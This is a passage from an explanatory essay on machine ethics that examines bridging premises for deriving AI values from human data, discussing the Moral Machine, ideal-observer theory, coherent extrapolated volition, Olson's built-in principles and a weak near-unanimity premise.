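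Kim and colleagues give two reasons to reject the premise. The first is that most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. This is a good objection to copying what people do, but a weaker one to copying what they endorse, because many people who cheat also think cheating is wrong. Suppose 60% of people in a town have exaggerated an insurance claim and 80% think doing so is wrong. An assistant that copied the townspeople's behaviour would often help a user exaggerate, but one that followed the majority's moral view would refuse.

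The second reason is that the premise defeats itself, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others. If so, a machine that took on people's values would also take on their wish not to copy one another. The machine could, without contradiction, copy only the values that people want copied. But "our values" would then need a more careful definition, and researchers would have to find out which values people want machines to have.

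Kim and colleagues (2019) add that some societies have condoned slavery and racism as well as practising them, an objection that also applies to endorsement. Developers could keep such material away from the machine, but its norms would then come from the developers' own principles. The researchers think this is reasonable as long as the developers state and justify those principles.

A developer's choice of whom a system learns from can easily go unnoticed. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. It behaved well partly because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to watch.

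Voting does not remove the need for a moral premise either. The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. One team proposed combining such answers with a method that scores each option by how people rank it. Kim and colleagues observe that this yields a moral conclusion only by assuming that the option with the highest score is the right one. Their counterexample is a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania that voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote. They add that the website's designers could keep racial prejudice out of the results by leaving race out of the dilemmas, but that this would also be an ethical choice.

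Kim and colleagues' proposal gives text a smaller role. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. For example, a man might steal a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would improve its security and he could no longer get away with it, so the principle forbids the theft. A poll or a corpus could help establish how shops would react, but it would not provide the principle. This approach avoids deriving morality from opinion, but many moral philosophers reject the principle. An anchored system therefore also needs a normative premise, and fewer people may accept this one than accept that stealing is wrong.

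### What people would endorse after reflection

People often have good reason to defer to what they would want if they knew more. Someone about to eat a poisonous mushroom wants to eat it only because she thinks it is safe. A bridging premise could therefore be that an AI system should follow what people *would* endorse if they were better informed and more reflective.

Philosophers have developed this idea as a theory of what "right" means. According to Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory (1952), an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knew all the non-moral facts, could imagine them vividly, and was impartial, calm and consistent. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related idea for advanced AI, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, the AI would do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people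 they wished to be.

Both proposals avoid simply copying the prejudices of a particular time. But each requires somebody to decide what counts as an improvement, as the case of a planter who sincerely defends slavery in 1850 shows:

| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| What should he learn? | Every fact about plantations that he could read in a report | What it is like to be enslaved |
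| What should change besides his knowledge? | Only his mistakes in reasoning | His partiality towards his own family and race |
| Which influences count as reflection? | Only arguments he weighs alone | Years of living among abolitionists |
| What if he and others still disagree afterwards? | Follow the majority | Act only where everyone agrees |

If the planter only learns more facts, he may go on defending slavery, since many planters already knew a great deal about it. If he also becomes impartial, he will probably condemn it, but impartiality is a moral ideal that he might reject. A researcher who makes him impartial because she expects this to lead him to the right answer is relying on her own view of slavery. She could defend impartiality on other grounds, but that would be a moral argument.

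Text provides some evidence about how people's views change. John Newton, an English slave-ship captain, later became a clergyman and condemned the slave trade in a pamphlet in 1788. By then he had known the conditions on the ships first-hand for decades, so information alone cannot explain the change. Other captains knew the same things and published no such pamphlet, and a corpus does not show what they would have thought after further reflection. A language model could write a plausible account of one of them changing his mind, but it would draw on what writers believe about moral growth. Predictions about a population that knew everything and reasoned perfectly would be even harder to check, because no such population has existed.

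A simpler approach is to build in the few moral principles that nearly everyone already accepts, such as the worth of a human being, and have the system check the norms it learns against them. Olson, who developed the norm-learning program with Forbus, argues for this in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022). He argues that a system that learns morality only from data can be right only by luck, because different data would have taught it the opposite. In his proposed test, researchers would train a system first on correct verdicts and then on the same verdicts reversed. The reversed training should change its verdicts on conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but not on killing.

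The test measures how firmly a system holds its principles, but not whether they are correct. A system whose built-in principles endorsed slavery would pass just as easily. Olson acknowledges a related objection, that building in principles may just mean deferring to whoever chose them. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of one society, though he takes the objection seriously. But many slaveholders could have accepted such an abstract principle, for example that human beings have worth, and still denied that it required them to free anyone.

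### A weak premise may be enough

Learning values from people may still work even though it requires a bridging premise. Medical researchers cannot deduce from a trial alone that doctors ought to prescribe a drug. They also need a premise such as "Doctors ought to prevent needless deaths", but almost everyone accepts that premise, so nobody thinks Hume's Law undermines medicine. Pigden has also pointed out that logic does not allow conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention them, but zoologists can get the premises they need by observing hedgehogs. People cannot check a moral premise as simply, but they can still find one they agree on.

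A suitable premise for an AI assistant might be "Other things being equal, do not do what nearly everyone affected would condemn." Suppose a user asks the assistant to get a refund on a flight, and it could do so by forging a doctor's note. Applying the premise requires only the fact that nearly everyone, including airline staff and other passengers, condemns forging medical notes. A model can learn this fact from text, and researchers can check it with a survey. No one has to identify the ideal observer or prove a theory of ethics first. The premise also covers many ordinary decisions that assistants make about other people's money, privacy and safety.

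The premise is weak partly because it gives no guidance where people disagree, as they do about eating meat. Like any rule that requires near-unanimity, it would not forbid slavery in a society where many people defended it. It also depends on what "affected" covers. Animals are affected by farming but cannot condemn it, and people who have not been born yet cannot condemn anything. Developers need additional premises for these cases, and fewer people will accept those premises.

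Near-universal acceptance of the premise does not prove it true, and treating that acceptance as proof would use the premise to justify itself. But people who accept an argument's premises can still be guided by it, even if it does not convince everyone else. If developers state their bridging premise, a critic who thinks that animals' interests should count can say exactly where she disagrees. That is harder if the developers say only that their system has learned human values.
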